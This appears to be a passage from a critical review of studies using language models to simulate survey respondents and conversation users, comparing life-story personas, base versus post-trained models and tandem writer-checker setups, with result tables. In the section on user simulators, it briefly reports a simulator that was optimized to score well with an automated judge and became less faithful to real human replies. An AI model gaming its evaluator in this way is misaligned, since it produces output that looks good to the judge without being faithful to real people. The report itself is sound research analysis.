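*Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) uses life stories as personas instead of lists of traits. The researchers gave base models the prompt "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 first-person answers. Because a story may not mention its narrator's age or income, they then asked the model demographic questions with the story as context. They asked each question several times to estimate the probability that the narrator had each trait.

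To simulate a survey, the researchers matched narrators to the real respondents. The score of a match is the product of the probabilities that the narrator has each of the respondent's traits. For example, if a narrator has a 0.9 probability of being a woman, 0.6 of being aged 50 to 64 and 0.7 of being a Democrat, the match with a respondent who has all three traits scores 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.38. In greedy matching, each respondent gets the best-scoring narrator, even if several respondents share one.

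The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers on three Pew surveys, where lower is better. The last row gives the distance between random halves of the human sample.

| Model and prompt | Biomedical and food issues | Political typology | AI and human enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, traits as a short biography | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama-3-70B, traits as questions and answers | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 |
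| Llama-3-70B, life story, greedy matching | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, traits as a short biography | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, traits as questions and answers | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, life story, greedy matching | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

For Llama, the stories improved on the better of the two trait lists by 3% to 10%. For Mixtral, a plain biography did better than the stories on two of the three surveys. Every simulated sample still differed from the public several times as much as two halves of the real sample differed from each other. The comparisons used only six to eight questions from each survey.

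The abstract claims improvements of up to 18% in matching answers and 27% in consistency. Gains of that size appear when Llama's greedy matching is compared with randomly assigned stories, a weaker baseline than a trait list. The researchers add the respondent's traits to the prompt after the story, so a random story often contradicts them. On the survey used for this comparison, random stories did worse than the biography alone with both models (0.270 against 0.254 for Llama, where lower is better).

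Moon and colleagues call instruction-tuned models completely unsuitable for this method. In their experience, these models write short, evasive life stories and, when given a story, choose only positive and helpful actions. The main results include no post-trained model, so their claim rests on experience rather than a measured comparison.

### Simulated partisans

A model asked to answer as a Republican may answer as a Republican would, or as a Democrat would expect a Republican to. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, call the first deep binding and the second shallow binding. They tested the difference with surveys in which Americans rate both parties, because a party's supporters and opponents see it very differently.

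They also lengthened the stories. A base model answered a series of open questions from an oral history project, with its earlier answers in the context, which produced interviews averaging about 2,500 tokens. Long base-model texts contain errors that short ones may not. A narrator who grew up in California may later claim to have always lived elsewhere, and the model may begin asking the questions itself or insert computer code. A post-trained model therefore read every answer and rejected those with clear contradictions or stray material, without judging the opinions in them.

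In the Pew survey, people rated the parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. The hostility gap is the average difference between supporters' and opponents' ratings of a party. Dividing this gap by Cohen's d, which the researchers also report, gives the spread of individual ratings. The table gives results for Democrats.

| Respondents | Hostility gap | Cohen's d | Implied spread | Wasserstein distance |
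|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.63 | 2.21 | 0.74 | |
| Mistral-Small base, trait questions and answers | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.02 | 0.174 |
| Mistral-Small base, shorter life story | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 0.103 |
| Mistral-Small base, long interview | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5-72B base, long interview | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.081 |
| GPT-4o agent | 1.26 | 3.63 | 0.35 | 0.155 |

With only a list of traits, Mistral-Small's simulated Democrats and Republicans hardly disagreed. The stories produced most of the real partisan gap. The GPT-4o agent, a post-trained system, wrote expert reflections on each persona and then reasoned about the likely answer. It came closer to the real average gap than any of the base models, but its simulated partisans varied about half as much as real ones, which made its standardized effect far too large.

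The agent's disadvantage depends on the group. For Republicans, its distance from the human answers was 0.146, compared with 0.126 to 0.143 for the five base models prompted with interviews. With both Qwen models, a shorter story worked better than the interview for Republicans.

The two setups differ in model, prompt and use of reasoning, so comparing them cannot show how much of the agent's narrowness came from post-training. Kang and colleagues cite Lyman and colleagues (2025) and the Psych-201 study for the broader finding that base models reproduce human behavior more faithfully than post-trained models in social-science uses.

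In tests on Mistral-Small with a third survey of partisans, longer interviews and a larger stock of interviews each lowered the distance from human answers. Using a post-trained critic to remove the base model's faulty answers cut the distance by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. *Anamnesis* (2026) provides the approach as an open platform where researchers can generate stories, balance them to match a target population and simulate answers to any set of questions.

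### Samples of a person's own dialogue

In newer work on conversation, Kang and colleagues replace the invented biography with text the real person has already written, such as a Reddit user's earlier comments in a thread. They argue that a short sample is enough to bind a model to a speaker, and that a researcher who needs demographics can ask the simulated speaker for them afterwards.

In the mixture, a sample of dialogue is direct evidence about z, because the person's vocabulary, spelling and mood are what the model has to predict next. A trait label helps only if the model has learned how people with that label write. In work on personality tests, Kang and colleagues argue that base models see word choice everywhere in their training data but rarely see a person's word choice together with that person's description of their own character, and even more rarely with two such descriptions.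 They report that simulated subjects match human averages on personality questionnaires well, but that the correlations between their traits are higher than in people.

The argument is plausible, but the experiments don't test it in isolation. The base models' lower perplexity on human replies, described in the section on conversation, shows that they use the context better than post-trained models do. But the study doesn't compare dialogue samples with trait lists or life stories, and it doesn't repeat the test without the person's earlier messages. It is therefore unclear how much of the prediction comes from knowing the speaker and how much from knowing the topic.

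### Population shares and individual choices

The most direct test of personas for individuals comes from Psych-201, the collection of experiment transcripts. Binz and colleagues placed a short interview before each transcript, covering the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire scores where available, and measured how much this improved the model's predictions of that participant's choices.

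Giving models information about participants, such as their age, made almost no difference to the models' predictions. The benefit ranged from d = −0.02 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to d = 0.02 for Llama-3.1-70B, and base models gained no more than post-trained ones. If the log losses had a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, a benefit of d = 0.02 would raise the probability of each response by about 1% of its value. The result also held in developmental experiments alone, where age is known to affect behavior.

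Other studies have found that personas bring a model's answers closer to those of a population, and the two findings are compatible. Suppose 60% of people under 30 and 40% of older people approve of a policy, and the two groups are equally large. A model that isn't given anyone's age predicts 50% for both. Giving it the age group corrects a ten-point error for each group. But the expected log loss for predicting one young person's answer falls only from 0.69 to 0.67, because young people disagree with each other.

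A score for shares also doesn't measure who gave which answer. If 60 of 100 real young people approve of something and 60 of 100 simulated young people do too, the simulated share is exactly right. But if each simulated person were paired at random with a real one, only 52 of the 100 pairs would agree on average. Varied personas can thus correct the spread of a model's answers without making any simulated person resemble a real one.

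Personas can improve predictions only slightly on Psych-201, because the transcript already contains everything the participant has done so far. After fifty choices between gambles, knowing a person's age adds little to what their choices show about their taste for risk. Any benefit would be largest in the first few trials, and averaging over whole sessions would dilute it. The test also described participants with a list of traits, so it does not rule out a benefit from a long life story or an interview with the actual participant.

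### Demographic groups in SimBench

Hu and colleagues used the second part of SimBench to test how well models simulate groups such as women or regular churchgoers. They drew on five large surveys, chose the questions on which demographic groups differed most, and compared each model's score for a group with its score for the general population on the same question.

All five models in this comparison scored lower on groups. The average loss was 1.3 points for DeepSeek-V3, 3.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.8 for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.9 for GPT-4.1. Claude lost more with extended reasoning, 4.6 points. The loss also varied with the trait that defined the group:

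| Trait that defines the group | Average change in SimBench score |
|---|---|
| Religiosity and religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

The target changed along with the prompt, so a negative number here does not mean that naming the group made the prediction worse. Measuring the value of the persona would require comparing two predictions of the same group's answers, one that names the group and one that reuses the national forecast. Hu and colleagues describe the losses as an upper bound because they selected the questions on which groups differ most. All five models are post-trained, so the comparison also cannot show whether base models handle groups better.

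### Tandem models

The critic that cleaned up the life stories suggests a method in which a base model writes and a post-trained model only checks. Kang and colleagues apply this method to conversation and call the result a tandem model. The base model proposes several replies, and the post-trained model picks one and must copy it word for word, so its style cannot enter the text.

They describe two ways of choosing. In one, the supervisor goes through the candidates in order and takes the first that passes every item on a checklist. If the base model could keep proposing until one passed, the distribution of replies would be

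p_tandem(u | c) = p(u | c) · a(u) / P(accept),

where a(u) is 1 for a reply that passes and 0 otherwise. This has the same form as the hard ban in the section on reward training, so the base model's variety survives among the replies that pass, but the tandem can never produce a human reply that the supervisor would reject.

In the other, the supervisor plans the user's next move, scores all the candidates and picks the best. If no scores tie, picking the best of N independent candidates gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the base model is log N − (N − 1)/N, whatever the scoring rule. With eight candidates that is 1.2 nats per reply. A very large pool would bring back the collapse the method is meant to avoid, because it would nearly always contain the kind of reply the supervisor scores highest.

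Each cell in the table gives scores, in order, for the base version of Mistral-Small-24B, its post-trained version, and a tandem in which the base version writes and post-trained Qwen3-14B selects. A higher MAUVE score means a closer match to human replies, and a higher Vendi score means more variety.

| Corpus | MAUVE | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97, 0.90, 0.93 | 6.2, 5.1, 5.4 |
| WildChat | 0.97, 0.62, 0.97 | 6.0, 5.5, 5.1 |
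| LMSYS-Chat | 0.95, 0.70, 0.94 | 6.2, 5.3, 5.3 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.67, 0.67, 0.87 | 5.1, 3.9, 3.9 |
| DialOp | 0.59, 0.49, 0.57 | 6.4, 4.8, 5.8 |

The tandem's clearest success was on MultiWOZ, where its MAUVE score was 0.19 higher than the base model's and its mixture of dialogue acts was closer to people's than that of any single model (a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.088, against 0.181 for the base model). On the other corpora, it roughly matched the base model or did slightly worse.

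Kang and colleagues write that tandem models achieve the best overall accuracy and diversity, but this overstates their diversity. The tandem was less varied than its base model on all five corpora, and less varied than the post-trained Mistral on WildChat.

The gain on MultiWOZ also depends on the writer. When the base version of Qwen3-14B proposed replies to the same supervisor, the MAUVE score was 0.40, compared with 0.71 for the base model alone. When post-trained Qwen3-14B both wrote and selected replies, the score was 0.10. Selection therefore cannot make up for a writer with a narrow range of replies, and it can worsen the output of a good one. A tandem has no simple formula for the probability of a given reply, so the results include no perplexity for it, and the evidence for its advantage comes from comparing whole sets of text.

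### Models trained to act as users

Another remedy is to train a model for the user's role. According to Kang and colleagues, Naous and colleagues (2025) argue that better assistants make worse simulators, and study models fine-tuned for simulation instead of base models. Training starts from a pretrained model, continues on human conversations, and keeps an objective tied to what people wrote. Naous and colleagues judge the results by how much of a user's intent the simulated messages cover, how varied the opening messages are, and whether an AI-text detector classifies the simulated messages as human-written.

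The approach resembles Centaur's training on human choices, which also helped with unfamiliar experiments. For conversation, no study has yet compared a trained user simulator, its base model and a tandem on the same human replies.

The training objective matters for simulators as much as it does for assistants. Kang and colleagues cite work in which developers rewarded a simulator for scoring well with an automated judge, after which it gave real human replies lower probability than before. They also object to a well-known Turing test result, in which judges picked a GPT model over a real person as the human 70% of the time. Judges would pick a perfect imitation 50% of the time. A model can be picked more often than real people by always giving the most typically human reply, which no population does. Kang and colleagues suggest training against a classifier that is updated along with the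 simulator and evaluates whole sets of replies, so that it can detect a lack of variety.

### The case for post-trained simulators

Base models have practical drawbacks that prediction scores only partly reflect. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models sometimes produce replies that don't fit the conversation and lose track of what the user wanted. In one WildChat example, the person asks a chatbot "What version are you", and the base version of Mistral-Small writes "How can we make you the me?" The post-trained version writes "What can you do?", which is bland but usable. A developer who needs thousands of simulated users to finish a task may prefer bland users to ones that lose track of it.

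Base models also produce more of the harmful text that post-training is meant to suppress. Kang and colleagues consider such text part of the realism for a study of how to moderate an online community, but suggest that the supervisor in a tandem filter it out when real people would read it.

Moon and colleagues note that most models in use are instruction-tuned, and that developers could preserve and share snapshots from before that tuning. Until they do, anyone who wants to simulate people with the strongest model has to use the post-trained version.

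Kang and colleagues observe that base and post-trained models both struggle to "unknow" what a given person would not have learned, which is a problem for simulating pupils. Base models reproduce many typical human mistakes, though usually less often than people make them. The researchers are exploring pairing the base model with a supervisor that estimates the chance that a person with a given background knows a fact, and lets the base model use the fact only that often.

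There is less evidence than commonly assumed that post-trained models stay on topic better over a long dialogue. Kang and colleagues cite studies in which prompted personas drift as a conversation goes on, but their own experiments replace a single turn of a real conversation, so they do not measure how soon either kind of model loses its persona when it plays a user from beginning to end. The activations in *The Assistant Axis* show that a post-trained model's character can shift with the latest message.
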